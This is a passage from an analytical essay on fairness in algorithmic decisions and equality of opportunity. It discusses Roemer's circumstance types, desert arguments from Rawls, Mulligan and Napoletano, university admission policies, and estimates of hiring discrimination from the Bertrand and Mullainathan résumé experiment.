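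It is less clear that this is Roemer's theory. Suppose that a model predicts a pass for 60 of 100 Asian students and 30 of 100 black students. The students in 40th place in the two groups have the same rank, so Roemer would compare them. Under predictive value parity, we would not compare them, because the model predicts that the Asian student will pass and the black student will fail. Heidari and colleagues get from ranks to predictions by treating everyone with the same prediction as having the same rank.

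Subtracting d causes a related problem. This doesn't affect the Rawlsian test, because everyone in a comparison has the same d. But people of equal rank can have different d. If d is £20,000 plus £2,000 per year of education, paying by years of education gives all four employees an advantage of zero. The firm then passes the luck egalitarian test even though it pays Ben £4,000 more than Alice, which is the inequality that ranks were meant to remove. The formula gives Roemer's answer only if the firm has already set d by rank.

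The table is still useful for showing what someone who chooses a test has to believe. Heidari and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and predictive value parity conflict because they rest on different moral assumptions, and that usually at most one set of assumptions is acceptable in a given case. Baumann, Hertweck and colleagues (2023), in *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML*, object that the scheme covers only tests that demand equality between groups. They add other patterns, such as guaranteeing each group a minimum or doing the best possible for the worst-off group.

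### The illustration with crime data

Heidari and colleagues had proposed a measure of the last kind. It maximizes the average utility of the worst-off group while keeping the model's error below a limit. The measure compares only group averages, so it doesn't require individual ranks.

They tested the new measure on data about 1,994 American communities, each described by 101 features such as average family income and the number of police officers. A linear model predicted violent crime per head, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with higher values meaning less crime. They treated communities with a non-white majority as the protected group. They compared the new measure with an earlier method that raises the predictions and so tends to even out the average size of the errors between groups. The earlier method quickly removed the differences in errors but left the worse-off group with much lower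 utility than the new measure did. They say that choosing the wrong measure could have "devastating" effects.

The result depends on utility formulas that they made up for the purpose, as they say. With y for the true value and ŷ for the prediction, the formulas are

white-majority community: u = (1 + 0.5ŷy) − 0.5ŷ

other community: u = (1 + 3ŷy + 2ŷ) − y

If y is 0.5 and the model predicts it correctly, a white-majority community gets a utility of 0.875 and another community gets 2.25. Whenever predictions are accurate, the white-majority communities do no better than the others and usually do worse. They also lose utility when the model predicts less crime, which the comparison method pushes it to do. So under these formulas, the "disadvantaged" group that suffers appears to be the white-majority one. The exercise confirms that a method designed to raise a given utility raises it more than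 a method designed for something else, but is not evidence that any fairness test harms minorities.

### Who decides what is a circumstance

Roemer leaves each society to decide what people are responsible for. He describes his theory as a tool for making policies that fit a society's own views, not as an account of what people are really responsible for. Heidari and colleagues likewise assume that experts and the people affected have already sorted an employee's features into those the employee is responsible for and those the employee is not.

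The results depend heavily on which circumstances are used to sort people into types. Roemer and the economist Julian Betts used records of American men who were 16 in the late 1960s to calculate what school spending would have equalized their chances of earning good wages at 30. If the men were sorted only by their parents' education, and the average budget was $2,500 per pupil, schools would have spent $5,360 on each boy whose parents had the least education and $1,110 on each whose parents had the most. The average wage would have been 2.6 per cent higher than with equal spending, but black men would still have made up 35.3 per cent of the lowest-paid fifth, compared with 38.1 per cent in reality.

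When Roemer and Betts added race to the types, spending on pupils with better-educated parents rose to $16,260 for black pupils and fell to $679 for white pupils. The average wage under this policy would have been about 2 per cent lower than under equal spending. A society that did not regard race as a circumstance could adopt the policy calculated without race and believe that it had equalized opportunity.

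Roemer replies that his vocabulary at least makes clear what people disagree about. Some opponents of affirmative action object to equal opportunity as he understands it, because they think scarce places should go to those with the most predicted merit. Others disagree about the list of circumstances, because they think poverty matters and race doesn't. This helps in a public debate, but it gives less guidance to a business owner with a salary model, whose employees may never have agreed on a list.

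Roemer holds that children below an age of consent, perhaps 16, are not responsible for what they do, so everything in a person's life up to then counts as circumstance. A firm that followed this view could not treat schooling before that age as effort. Roemer accepts that this may leave adults responsible for little of what they achieve. He would respond by spending more on early childhood rather than lowering the age.

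### Drawing the types more finely

With only a few types, the method counts as effort many advantages that come from unmeasured circumstances. Roemer calls this a politically conservative error and treats his estimates of how much inequality comes from circumstances as minimums. Roemer and Trannoy describe a Swedish study that sorted men into 1,152 types by their parents' income and education, family structure, number of siblings, and own IQ and body mass index at 18. Social circumstances apart from IQ accounted for 15.3 to 18.7 per cent of income inequality, and IQ for about 12 per cent.

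Finer types create the opposite problem. Suppose the firm also sorts employees by whether their parents went to university, and that Ben's and Alice's parents did but Bob's and Anna's did not. Each of the four is now alone in a type and ranks first in it, so all should earn the same, although Ben has more than twice as much education as Anna. If every difference between people counted as a circumstance, no effort would be left to reward. Well before that point, a firm would have too few employees in each type to compare. With 500 employees and Roemer's 128 types, there would be about four people in each.

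Roemer limits what counts as a circumstance. When a colleague suggested using brain scans as circumstances in a study of several countries, he refused. He believes that every action has a corresponding brain state, whether or not the person is responsible for it, so finding the brain state does not excuse anyone. Before counting something as a circumstance, he wants a theory of how it causes what people do. This rules out sorting people by whatever happens to predict their income, as a learning program would probably do.

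### Whether rank measures effort

Two people of the same type can differ for reasons that have little to do with how hard they try. Jenkins, in *Effort as Responsibility*, takes up Roemer's example of smoking, in which black male steelworkers form one type and white female professors another. A steelworker who likes company spends his evenings among heavy smokers and limits himself to a couple of cigarettes. Another goes home alone and is never tempted. The second man ranks higher for restraint because he smokes less, even though the first has exercised more of it. Among professors, whose friends don't smoke, it may be the sociable ones who never need to resist.

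Jenkins makes a similar point about schools. A pupil in a poor town may be unusually sensitive to how few prospects she has, and give up while classmates of the same type carry on. Her low rank among them would count as lack of effort. Jenkins accepts that defining types more finely could deal with some such cases, but doubts that it could capture how differently individuals respond to the same injustice.

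Jenkins reports an objection from Mathias Risse and Susan Hurley that a person's rank depends on how other people behave. If Ben resigned, Bob would become the top-ranked man without studying any more. Roemer replies that people cannot control what others in their type do, but can control where they fall within the range of conduct open to that type. This is a reasonable answer for a type of 8,000 people, where one resignation hardly affects anyone's rank. It is weaker if everyone in the type tries harder, because then nobody's rank improves. Hana's classmates made the same complaint about a fixed supply of good grades.

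Roemer infers effort from outcomes, so he assumes that the highest earners among people with the same circumstances tried hardest. A firm that set pay this way would be using its own past salaries as evidence of what people deserve. If a manager had always overpaid his friends, the firm would count them as hard workers. The firm needs a separate measure, such as years of education, and must then justify treating it as a measure of effort.

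Other researchers use effort without ranking anyone. *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019) compares how much effort members of each group would need to reach a given reward by imitating suitable role models. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) requires the average minimum effort that rejected loan applicants would need for approval to be the same in each group. These measures concern the effort people would still have to make, so they do not depend on judging how hard anyone has tried. But the lending measure does not account for how many applicants were rejected, so a bank could satisfy it while rejecting ten people from one group and a hundred from another.

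Roemer generally responds to examples like the two steelworkers by saying that philosophers hold social science to an ideal standard. He wants policies that are approximately right, and every model leaves something out. He admits that his method counts some luck as effort, such as being in the right place at the right time, and he sees no remedy except to measure more circumstances.

That answer works much better for public spending than for salaries. A government can give more money to schools whose pupils have poorly educated parents without deciding whether any particular pupil is lazy. But a firm that pays Bob £28,000 because of his rank has judged Bob, and if it is wrong about him, a method that is right on average does not help him.

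Elizabeth Anderson and Norman Daniels object that testing people's responsibility is intrusive and demeaning. Roemer answers that policymakers can study a small sample and then adopt a policy that treats everyone alike. In an example from Roemer and Trannoy, rich and poor people both get cancer, but only the poor get tuberculosis. A health ministry trying to equalize chances of a long life would spend $13,027 on each case of tuberculosis and $686 on each case of cancer. To maximize average life expectancy, it would instead spend $10,571 and $1,915. Under either policy, doctors don't need to ask how rich patients are or how they have lived. Similarly, a firm could pay for training that is open to every employee but helps those with little education most.

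Roemer thinks merit should sometimes outweigh equal opportunity. He would have early schooling aim only to equalize children's achievements, but he would have surgeons' qualifying exams judge only skill, because patients depend on the result. He thinks merit should count more the closer a job is to the people it serves. Patients' needs are a good reason to let the best surgeon operate, but they are not in themselves a reason to pay her more than a colleague who started with greater disadvantages.

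## University admission when merit was formed unequally

A university place, unlike a surgeon's post, mostly affects the person who gets it, so a university has less reason than a hospital to ignore how its applicants became good. Mulligan gives the example of Daisy and Myrtle, who are competing for a place at Yale. Daisy is the stronger applicant because her rich parents sent her to an elite high school. Suppose Daisy scores 88 on an admission test and Myrtle, who is just as talented and hard-working, scores 80 but would also have scored 88 if she had gone to Daisy's school.

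### What the university owes Myrtle

Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan distinguish narrow, middle and broad views of equality of opportunity in *Relative notions of fairness*. On the narrow view, which is close to formal equality of opportunity, a university should treat similar applicants similarly, judging them as they are when they apply. Daisy therefore gets the place, and the university owes Myrtle nothing. The university may have to drop irrelevant criteria or collect better information, but the three writers don't count that as a burden because it also helps the university choose good students. Computer scientists call the corresponding test individual fairness. The test doesn't specify what makes two applicants similar, so a university could compare them by how much they would gain from a place instead of by their marks.

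On the middle view, the university should assess Daisy and Myrtle as equals, because the gap between their scores comes from schooling that neither of them chose. This costs the university money, at least at first. It may need to run summer classes before the degree begins, or introductory courses that assume less knowledge. Myrtle may also get lower grades than Daisy for years before she catches up in the labour market. An employer that hires promising but less prepared people also risks losing them to another firm before it recovers the cost of training them. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think that some institutions should bear such costs even if they never get the money back.

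The broad view is Rawls's fair equality of opportunity, which covers schooling long before students apply to a university like Yale. If local taxes buy better schools in rich districts, it requires the government to find similar funding for poor ones, which taxpayers pay for every year.

| View | Who should get the place | Where the correction happens | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Daisy | Only in better criteria and data | No one |
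| Middle | Either, since the university treats them as equals | In the admission decision | The university, which may pass on the cost |
| Broad | Either, since Myrtle would have arrived with an 88 | In schools, throughout childhood | Taxpayers |

The last column follows the three writers, but it understates what applicants lose. If Yale has one place left and draws lots for it, Daisy loses half her chance of getting in, although she did nothing to cause the inequality. For the narrow view, "no one" means only that no one suffers a new loss, and Myrtle still bears the disadvantage she already had.

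The middle view also requires information that the narrow view excludes. To estimate how Myrtle would have done with better schooling, the university has to know about her family and school, and perhaps her race. On the narrow view, race has nothing to do with her ability to study and should play no part in the decision.

### Rawls's objection to desert

All three views assume that people with similar merit should have similar chances, so they all let talent and effort justify some inequality. Rawls doubted that anyone deserves the rewards of either. He wrote that we do not deserve our natural talents "any more than we deserve our initial starting place in society". His doubt extends to Myrtle's hard work, because he thought the character that makes people work hard "depends in good part upon fortunate family and social circumstances", for which they can claim no credit.

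If he is right, giving everyone good schools would not make the winner deserving. Suppose Myrtle had Daisy's schooling and scored 90, because she was born quicker or her parents had taught her to persist. She would owe the two extra marks to luck in her genes or upbringing.

Mulligan sets out the argument in three premises before rejecting it:

1. A person deserves something on some basis only if they deserve the basis.
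2. Nobody deserves a basis that originated in fortunate family or social circumstances.
3. Every supposed basis for desert originated in such circumstances.

It follows that nobody deserves anything on any basis. On this argument, even the mathematician Terence Tao does not deserve the Fields Medal for his work, because the work depended on gifts he had done nothing to deserve. At seven he already had more mathematical ability than most adults. The argument is compatible with free will, since Tao could have freely chosen to work on number theory and still not deserve those gifts.

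Alan Zaitchik thought the argument must be unsound because it implies that nobody could ever deserve anything. George Sher rejected the first premise, arguing that the demand for a further basis can stop at something like effort, as long as people do not differ too much in their ability to make an effort. Mulligan argues that the word "originated" is ambiguous. If it means "originated wholly", the third premise is false, because a person who bakes a pie has chosen to bake it. If it means "originated partly", the second premise is too strong, because the baker still has a claim to a slice even if a friend picked the apples. He thinks that in the best version of the objection to desert, a claim to deserve something gets weaker the more its basis depends on luck.

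Rawls's objection does not imply that universities should admit students at random. He accepted that fair rules create legitimate expectations, so if a university promised a place to everyone with at least 85 marks, Daisy would be entitled to one.

### Mulligan's reply

Mulligan divides the sources of merit into free choices, social circumstances and genes. Merit that comes from free choices causes no difficulty for desert. If identical twins grow up alike and only one studies widget-making, she deserves the job at the widget factory more than her twin does.

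He agrees with Rawls that social circumstances weaken desert, but he treats this as a reason for the state to equalize opportunity. He would accept spending ten times as much on a poor child's education as on a rich child's if necessary. The actual ratio may be lower, since he cites research in which school spending affected poor children's later incomes about twice as strongly as other children's.

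Mulligan argues that people are not lucky to have their genes, because they could not have had any others. He draws on the philosopher Saul Kripke, who argued that a person could not have come from a different egg and sperm. The Queen might have given up the throne, but a child of other parents would have been somebody else. Mulligan thinks it would be just as odd to call Bruce Springsteen lucky not to be an international trade agreement, because he could not have been one. On this view, a woman who wins a beauty contest because of her genes deserves the prize, while one whose rich relative left her the money for plastic surgery may not. Mulligan also regards a person's capacity for effort as part of who they are, so he thinks it makes no sense to ask whether someone deserves it.

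On this account, the eight marks Daisy gained because of her school don't strengthen her claim to the place. But if the girls had gone to equally good schools and Myrtle had done better because of inborn talent, Myrtle would deserve the place.

### Luck in rivals and responsibility for talent

Napoletano (2023), in *Can Essentiality of Origin Save Meritocracy From The Luck Objection?*, accepts for the sake of argument that people's genes are not a matter of luck. He replies that whether other people want their talents still is. When the television series *The Queen's Gambit* made chess popular, strong players could contribute much more to the economy by playing online, though their talent had not changed. People are also lucky or unlucky in their competitors. The second-best musician in a country would deserve more if the best had never been born. Myrtle's chance of a place likewise depends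 on who else applies, so her rank among the applicants could easily have been different even if she could not have had different genes.

Mulligan already excludes some kinds of luck. He thinks people don't deserve the extra income they get only because their skill is rare, and he bases desert on how well someone acts, so a good investment that fails by accident still counts as good. Napoletano accepts that these rules would make income depend less on luck. But a struggling actor can be as skilled and diligent as a successful programmer, and Mulligan would still say the programmer deserves more, because programming is in greater demand.

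Napoletano's deeper criticism is that luck undermines desert only because people are not responsible for what they get by luck. Myrtle's genes may be essential to her, but she is no more responsible for them than if she had won them in a lottery. If desert requires responsibility, Kripke's argument does not help Mulligan. Mulligan could answer that talk of being responsible for one's own nature makes no sense. Napoletano replies that a claim can be necessarily false and still make sense, as "two plus two equals five" does.

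He also uses Daisy's case to criticize Mulligan, who uses the aboutness principle to explain why Daisy's schooling weakens her claim. But Daisy's high marks are facts about her, even if her parents' money helped to cause them. A better explanation is that she is only partly responsible for her marks.

This is a strong objection to Mulligan's use of the aboutness principle. It is less clear that all desert requires responsibility, since diners poisoned by a restaurant deserve compensation even though they are not responsible for being poisoned. Napoletano says that compensation for bad luck is a separate kind of desert, and a university place is more like a reward than like compensation. But his view is also a problem for anyone who wants universities to reward ability. If Myrtle can deserve a place only for what she is responsible for, her inborn talent gives her no claim to it, and her effort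 gives her a claim only to the extent that it does not come from her upbringing.

### Affirmative action as a demand of merit

In a later article, *Meritocracy, meritocratic education, and equality of opportunity*, Napoletano (2024) argues that a belief in merit may require affirmative action, the practice of giving some preference to applicants from disadvantaged groups. Critics of the practice often complain that it departs from merit.

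Napoletano thinks that students deserve university places only in an institutional sense. A skilled hitman may deserve a raise by the standards of his crime syndicate, although morally he deserves prison. Likewise, a good student deserves a place because she serves the university's aims, whatever those are. Napoletano doubts that this is moral desert, because moral desert should be proportional to its basis. But a tiny difference in academic ability can decide who gets a very valuable place, and being unusually caring seldom earns anyone a place.

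If people should morally deserve their jobs and incomes, as meritocrats believe, then no one's economic success should depend on having had better schools. University places do a lot to determine who succeeds. A consistent meritocrat therefore has a reason to support affirmative action, or even a ban on private schools, when such policies offset advantages of class. This reason does not apply to school prizes for attendance, which make little difference to anyone's career. (Mulligan himself considers most affirmative action unjust.)

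Elizabeth Anderson objects that complaints about other children's better schooling rest on envy. In her view, justice requires only that every child get an education good enough to live with others as an equal, and parents may then buy more. Napoletano answers that the result can be unjust even if Daisy's better schooling does not harm Myrtle. If Daisy gets a job she does not deserve, the distribution is unjust by the meritocrat's standard. This answer succeeds against a meritocrat, but Anderson is not one, and Napoletano admits that few political philosophers are.

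Napoletano's argument supports affirmative action only where it offsets unequal opportunity. Giving Daisy extra marks because she belongs to a disadvantaged racial group would not do that if her family's wealth had already given her every advantage in developing her abilities. It might do so if racial discrimination had held her back despite the money.

### When the competition starts

Even someone who believes in rewarding merit has to choose when to start counting it. Roemer asks when the competition starts, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use his question to explain why students and senior employees may need different treatment. An 18-year-old did not choose her parents or, usually, her schools, and she has had little time to overcome their effects. A 45-year-old applying to run a department has a record of more than twenty years of adult work, and it seems fairer to judge that record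 as it stands.

Mulligan makes a similar division. He would have the state intervene heavily in childhood, through schooling and health care, and afterwards do little more than stop employers from discriminating on grounds unrelated to merit.

But a career can preserve the effects of an unfair start. Suppose Yale admits Daisy at 18, and a law firm hires her because she went to Yale and gives her its most important cases. At 45 she has a better record than Myrtle, who went to a college where the firm never recruits. A second firm that compares only their careers will treat the results of the admission decision as merit. The narrow view is more convincing for senior employees if universities and first employers have already dealt with the effects of unequal schooling.

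There is still a good reason to treat the two ages differently. Correcting for Myrtle's school at 18 gives her decades to use her education, while correcting for it at 45 might mean appointing someone who has never run a large case to supervise people who have. The three writers add that employers have more reason to give less weight to a missing qualification if they can help someone acquire it on the job.

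People also disagree about how responsible students are for their results in the last years of school. Daisy could say that she and Myrtle were both old enough at 16 to decide how hard to study, so differences that arose after that are fair. The university could reply that Daisy was still at the school her parents had chosen, with teachers Myrtle didn't have.

### When groups should have equal admission rates

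A university usually cannot calculate what Myrtle would have scored at another school. It might instead require demographic parity, meaning equal admission rates for groups that had unequal opportunities. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan explain that this can make sense even though individuals differ in talent and ambition. If those differences average out between large groups, the university can admit the groups at equal rates and still choose among individuals by merit.

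Suppose 100 people apply from each of two groups and the university has 40 places. Thirty applicants from group A and ten from group B have scores above its usual cut-off. Under demographic parity, each group gets 20 places, so ten people from group A lose places to ten from group B with lower scores.

In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021) distinguish between the potential people have at birth, the abilities they develop, and the measurements a university sees. They use "life's bias" for differences between potential and ability that come from schools, family income and other influences, and "measurement bias" for differences between ability and measurement that come from a bad test.

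If the two groups are equally able and the test underrates group B, equal admission rates correct a mistake, and justifying them doesn't require the belief that the university should overlook differences in ability. But if group B is less well prepared because its schools were worse, equal rates favour people who know less at present. Justifying this requires a moral argument, and the obvious one is that applicants are no more responsible for bad schools than for bad tests.

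This suggests that a university should equalize the rates if and only if the groups have equal potential and either the measurements are biased or life's bias is unjust. Applying this rule requires a theory of justice, because life's bias is not always unjust. Some philosophers hold that parents do nothing unjust when they read to their children at bedtime, even if the habit is more common in some cultures and raises those children's test scores. A luck egalitarian would object to the resulting inequality, because children don't choose whether their parents read to them.

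Hertweck and colleagues then reject the rule because of two counterexamples. In one, poverty caused by discrimination forces mothers in one group to live near polluting factories, so more of their babies would be born with a severe disorder. Doctors have a test that predicts the disorder perfectly and a treatment that prevents it but causes migraines. The two groups had equal potential, and the cause of the difference is unjust. Yet nobody has any reason to want equal treatment rates, because they would mean leaving a sick child untreated or giving a healthy one migraines.

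In the other case, drones rescue people from a flood. They can save more lives in a crowded city than in the suburbs, so people in the suburbs are ten times less likely to be rescued. One group lives mostly in the suburbs by free choice. Hertweck and colleagues think fairness favours more equal rescue rates for the groups because everyone needs rescuing equally, even though no injustice caused the difference. They admit this example is less decisive and would balance fairness against the number of lives saved.

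The example of the disorder shows that an unjust cause is not enough to justify equal rates, but admission differs because Myrtle wants the place, whereas a healthy child's parents do not want the treatment. Getting the place might still harm her if the course were so far beyond her that she failed, and the summer classes of the middle view would help with that. So the case for equal admission rates depends partly on what a university does after it admits people.

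Demographic parity has other weaknesses as a test of admissions. If the university discouraged a random half of group B from applying, it could halve the group's places and still pass. It could also pass while giving all of group B's places to the group's richest members. If the groups are races, the test doesn't ensure that any place goes to someone who went to a school like Myrtle's.

### Merit-based admission over many generations

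Even if a university judged everyone's present ability perfectly, its decisions would affect the next generation. *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) models this for two groups that start out with equal potential. Each group has N people, and each person is either a high type, likely to succeed in life, or a low type. A college has places for a share α of the whole population, where α is less than half.

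The college takes high types first, fills all its places and admits the same share of each type from both groups. This satisfies equalized odds. If x_A and x_B are the groups' shares of high types, and there are too few places for all the high types, group A gets

2Nα × x_A/(x_A + x_B)

places. If there are places left over after every high type is in, the college shares them out in proportion to each group's number of low types. Pokharel and colleagues proved that no other rule without random choice meets all three conditions.

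Each person who attends becomes or remains a high type with probability p. A rejected high type remains one with a much lower probability q, and a rejected low type stays low. The next generation inherits these types, and the college selects again.

When rejection has the same effects in both groups, both end up with an average share αp of high types, whatever the starting point. With places for 30 per cent of the population and p at 0.9, that share is 27 per cent. The gap closes because the group that is behind has more low types, so it gets more of the leftover places. Once the total number of high types has settled, these figures imply that the gap shrinks by only about 14 per cent per generation, so it takes nearly five generations to halve. It takes longer when college is more effective, because those who get in are more likely to pass on their advantage.

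Chance can also reopen the gap after it has closed. In simulations with about ten people per group and places for a tenth of the population, at some point nearly all the high types came from one group. The effect almost disappears in large groups, so it matters more for a fellowship with a few winners than for a state's universities.

The result changes if membership of the leading group brings a small advantage. Pokharel and colleagues added a probability ε of becoming a high type for people whom the college rejects, but only in the group that currently has more high types. They have in mind things like friends who can recommend someone for a job. Suppose ε is 0.03, q is zero and the other figures stay the same. Their equations then give long-run shares of high types of about 35 per cent in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. If ε is at least

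2α(1 − p)/(1 − 2α),

which is 0.15 here, the other group ends up with no high types and no college places.

In a more detailed simulation, ability varied continuously and parents passed it on imperfectly. Each group had 500 people, and college raised students' ability by an average of one standard deviation, measured by the spread of ability at the start. An average boost of only 0.06 standard deviations for rejected members of the leading group gave that group about 60 per cent of places in the long run. Adding places reduced the gap between the groups but did not remove it.

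The permanent gap follows from the assumption that rejected people benefit from belonging to the leading group, while the trailing group has nothing to offset this. The researchers acknowledge that rejected low types also have no other way up in the basic model. The result might be quite different in a country with good adult education, or with employers who don't recruit through friends. Still, the model gives a reason to doubt that fair selection each year produces fair opportunity over time. The college judges everyone's ability correctly and treats equally able people in both groups alike, yet a child's prospects come to depend on which group got ahead by chance. Because the cause lies outside the college, the case fits the broad view better than the middle one.

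### Admission rules that do not use race

American universities have lost one way of applying the middle view. *A Mechanism-Based Planning Framework for Equitable and Merit-Preserving University Admissions* (Lee, 2025) recounts how the law changed. In *Regents of the University of California v. Bakke*, the Supreme Court barred racial quotas but let universities consider race as one factor among many. In *Gratz v. Bollinger*, it struck down a system that automatically awarded points for race. In 2023, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*, it effectively prohibited the explicit use of race in admissions, though applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives.

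One can defend the 2023 ruling by appeal to individual desert, because race is a poor guide to what a particular applicant has overcome. It puts the children of surgeons and cleaners in the same group. But race can also limit people's opportunities in ways that family background does not capture, as in Roemer and Betts's calculations for school spending. A university that corrects only for poverty may likewise leave much of the effect of race in place.

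One alternative is to rank students within their own schools. Texas guarantees admission to its state-funded universities to students who graduate in the top 10 per cent of their high-school class. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan think this fits the middle view when opportunity depends on where people live, because it finds able and ambitious students without penalising them for poorly funded schools. In effect, it ranks students within types, as Roemer does, with each school as a type. Unlike England's 2020 grading model, the Texas rule does not use the school's past results.

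Suppose two high schools each have 100 graduates, and a statewide test would give 18 of 20 university places to the richer school and two to the poorer one. Under the Texas rule, each school gets ten. Eight more students at the poorer school gain places, and the students ranked 11th to 18th at the richer school lose theirs. Myrtle benefits if she is in the top ten at the poorer school. She does not benefit if she won a scholarship to Daisy's school and finished 15th there, even though her family is poor. A rich student who moves to the poorer school for the final year might gain. The rule can increase racial diversity without mentioning race, but only if the schools differ in their racial make-up.

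South Korea offers some evidence on how geographic admission policies work. Seoul National University has a separate admission track meant to promote regional balance. Lee reports that the share of admitted students from schools in the Seoul metropolitan area nevertheless rose from 51.6 per cent in 2020 to 61.5 per cent in 2024. Students from the regional track graduated with slightly better average grades than regular entrants, 3.67 against 3.61, so there is no sign in those grades that the track admitted people who could not cope. The Korean figures are only a loose guide to the effects of the Texas guarantee, which covers every school and does not reserve a track for certain regions.

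Lee proposes to correct for each applicant's own socioeconomic position instead. The university first fills its normal places by test score alone. It then gives each remaining applicant a corrected score:

corrected score = test score + k × (0.5 − S)

Here S is the applicant's socioeconomic rank in the national population, from 0 for the poorest to 1 for the richest, and k sets how strong the correction is. Anyone whose corrected score reaches the score of the last regular entrant gets an extra place. Everyone who would have been admitted without the scheme still is, so Daisy could not complain that she had lost her place to Myrtle.

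Lee tried the rule on the mathematics scores of 6,377 Korean 15-year-olds in PISA 2022, an international survey of school students. The top tenth, 638 students, had at least 666.62 points and counted as regular entrants. With k at 15, a student who scored 663 and ranked a fifth of the way up the socioeconomic scale would get 4.5 extra points and a place, but a student who scored 650 would not get a place, however poor. The rule admitted four extra students with k at 5, six with k at 10 and nine with k at 15, all from the poorer half of the sample.

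These numbers are small because the corrections are small. Even at the highest setting, the poorest student could gain only 7.5 points, while a one-standard-deviation difference in socioeconomic status goes with a gap of several dozen points. On the middle view, a university that believed most of this gap came from unequal opportunity would have to correct for much more of it, and so pay for many more places. Lee leaves the strength of the correction to political choice, within limits set by budgets and capacity.

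The scheme also leaves some competition between rich and poor applicants. If the university can add nine places, it could instead give them to the nine students with the next-best scores. A student from a well-off family who scored 666 might ask why a place went to someone who scored 663. The university would have to answer that the lower score, earned with fewer advantages, showed at least as much merit, which is the judgement Daisy would have disputed.

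## Screening résumés and estimating who deserved a callback

Lee's admission scheme starts from a test score that every applicant has. An employer that wants a program to screen job applications often has nothing comparable, because it never learns how well the people it rejected would have done the job. The only label it has for every applicant is whether its recruiters called them back for an interview.

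A classifier trained on that label learns to predict whom the recruiters chose. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply, and 20 in each group are good enough for an interview. The recruiters call back all 20 of the white applicants but only 10 of the Black ones. A program that copied every decision would be 100 per cent accurate by the firm's records. It would also pass the equal opportunity measure, because the 10 Black applicants whom the recruiters wrongly turned away are labelled "no callback" and so don't count towards the true positive rate.

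### The experiment in Boston and Chicago

The best-known evidence that such records are biased comes from Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* They answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer service jobs with invented résumés. Each employer typically received two higher-quality résumés and two lower-quality ones. In each pair, one résumé had a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington, and the other had a name such as Emily Walsh. The higher-quality résumés had a little more experience, fewer gaps in employment, or extras such as a certificate or an honour.

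Résumés with white names received a callback 9.65 per cent of the time, and those with Black names 6.45 per cent. A white name increased callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did. Employers that advertised themselves as "Equal Opportunity Employers" treated Black names no better than other employers did. The two economists assigned the names at random, so the gap can't be due to qualifications, and it is a plain breach of formal equality of opportunity. But most résumés with white names got no callback either, so we can't tell from the gap which of the rejected Black applicants deserved one.

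### The desert decision

Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, try to estimate this. They suppose that behind each recorded decision Y there is an unobserved "desert decision" Y*, the one the person deserves for their actions, efforts or abilities. It equals 1 if Lakisha deserved a callback and 0 if she did not. Their measure of unfairness is the share of decisions that differ from the deserved one:

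θ = P(Y ≠ Y*)

Refusing a deserved callback counts as discrimination, and granting an undeserved one counts as preferential treatment. An employer would predict from the start whether each applicant deserved a callback (Y*), rather than predicting whether they received one (Y) and then correcting the predictions to satisfy a fairness test.

Nobody has a record of Y*, so the method needs three assumptions. In the résumé experiment they are as follows:

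1. Applicants with the same qualifications are equally likely to deserve a callback, whatever their race.
2. Employers never give a Black applicant an undeserved callback or refuse a white applicant a deserved one.
3. Some recorded feature with two values helps to predict who deserves a callback but does not affect how unfairly employers treat people. Zhang and colleagues use Bertrand and Mullainathan's division of the résumés into higher and lower quality.

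Suppose an experimenter sends out 400 résumés that are alike apart from name and quality, and gets these callbacks:

| | Lower-quality résumés | Higher-quality résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Black names | 15 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| White names | 28 of 100 | 46 of 100 |

Let L and H be the shares of lower- and higher-quality résumés that deserve a callback. Let a be the share of deserved callbacks that employers refuse to Black applicants, and b the share of undeserving white applicants whom they call back anyway. Black applicants get only deserved callbacks, so

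L(1 − a) = 0.15 and H(1 − a) = 0.30

Dividing the second by the first removes a and leaves H = 2L. Employers reject only white applicants who deserve rejection, so the white rejection rates are

(1 − L)(1 − b) = 0.72 and (1 − H)(1 − b) = 0.54

Dividing again removes b and leaves 1 − H = 0.75(1 − L). The only solution is L = 0.2 and H = 0.4, which gives a = 25 per cent and b = 10 per cent. Employers therefore denied Black applicants 5 + 10 deserved callbacks and gave white applicants 8 + 6 undeserved ones. That makes 29 wrong decisions out of 400, so θ is 7.25 per cent.

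In real data, the four unknowns vary with experience, education, occupation and so on, and callback rates are noisy. Zhang and colleagues therefore fit smooth curves for all four at once, choosing the curves that make the observed callbacks most likely.

### Simulated applicants and real résumés

The first test of the method used simulated people whose deserved decisions were known. The table gives results for samples of 4,000 when all three assumptions held. Each figure is the chance that a method scores a random person with the favourable decision above a random person without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

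| Method | Predicting the deserved decision | Predicting the recorded decision |
|---|---|---|
| Desert method | 0.820 | 0.606 |
| Reweight the records to reduce bias | 0.795 | 0.676 |
| Leave out the person's group | 0.766 | 0.628 |
| Force the group to have no average effect | 0.735 | 0.628 |
| No correction | 0.603 | 0.772 |

The desert method did best on data built to fit it, as expected. The reversal between the columns is more useful, because an employer that compared the five methods by how well they matched its own files would choose the one worst at finding deserving people.

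Zhang and colleagues estimate that 1.61 per cent of the decisions on Bertrand and Mullainathan's 4,870 résumés were undeserved (95 per cent confidence interval 0.85 to 2.36). That is about 78 decisions, a large number relative to the roughly 390 callbacks. Nearly all the estimated unfairness was discrimination against Black applicants rather than favouritism towards white ones.

The figure of 1.6 per cent follows almost directly from the first two assumptions. If every wrong decision either hurts a Black applicant or helps a white one, every such decision widens the gap in callback rates. Because half the résumés had Black names, the overall share of wrong decisions must be half that gap. The gap is 9.65 − 6.45 = 3.2 percentage points, and half of it is 1.6. (In the worked example the rates are 37 and 22.5 per cent, and half the difference is 7.25.) The third assumption is needed only to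 divide the total between discrimination and favouritism and to find out where each occurred.

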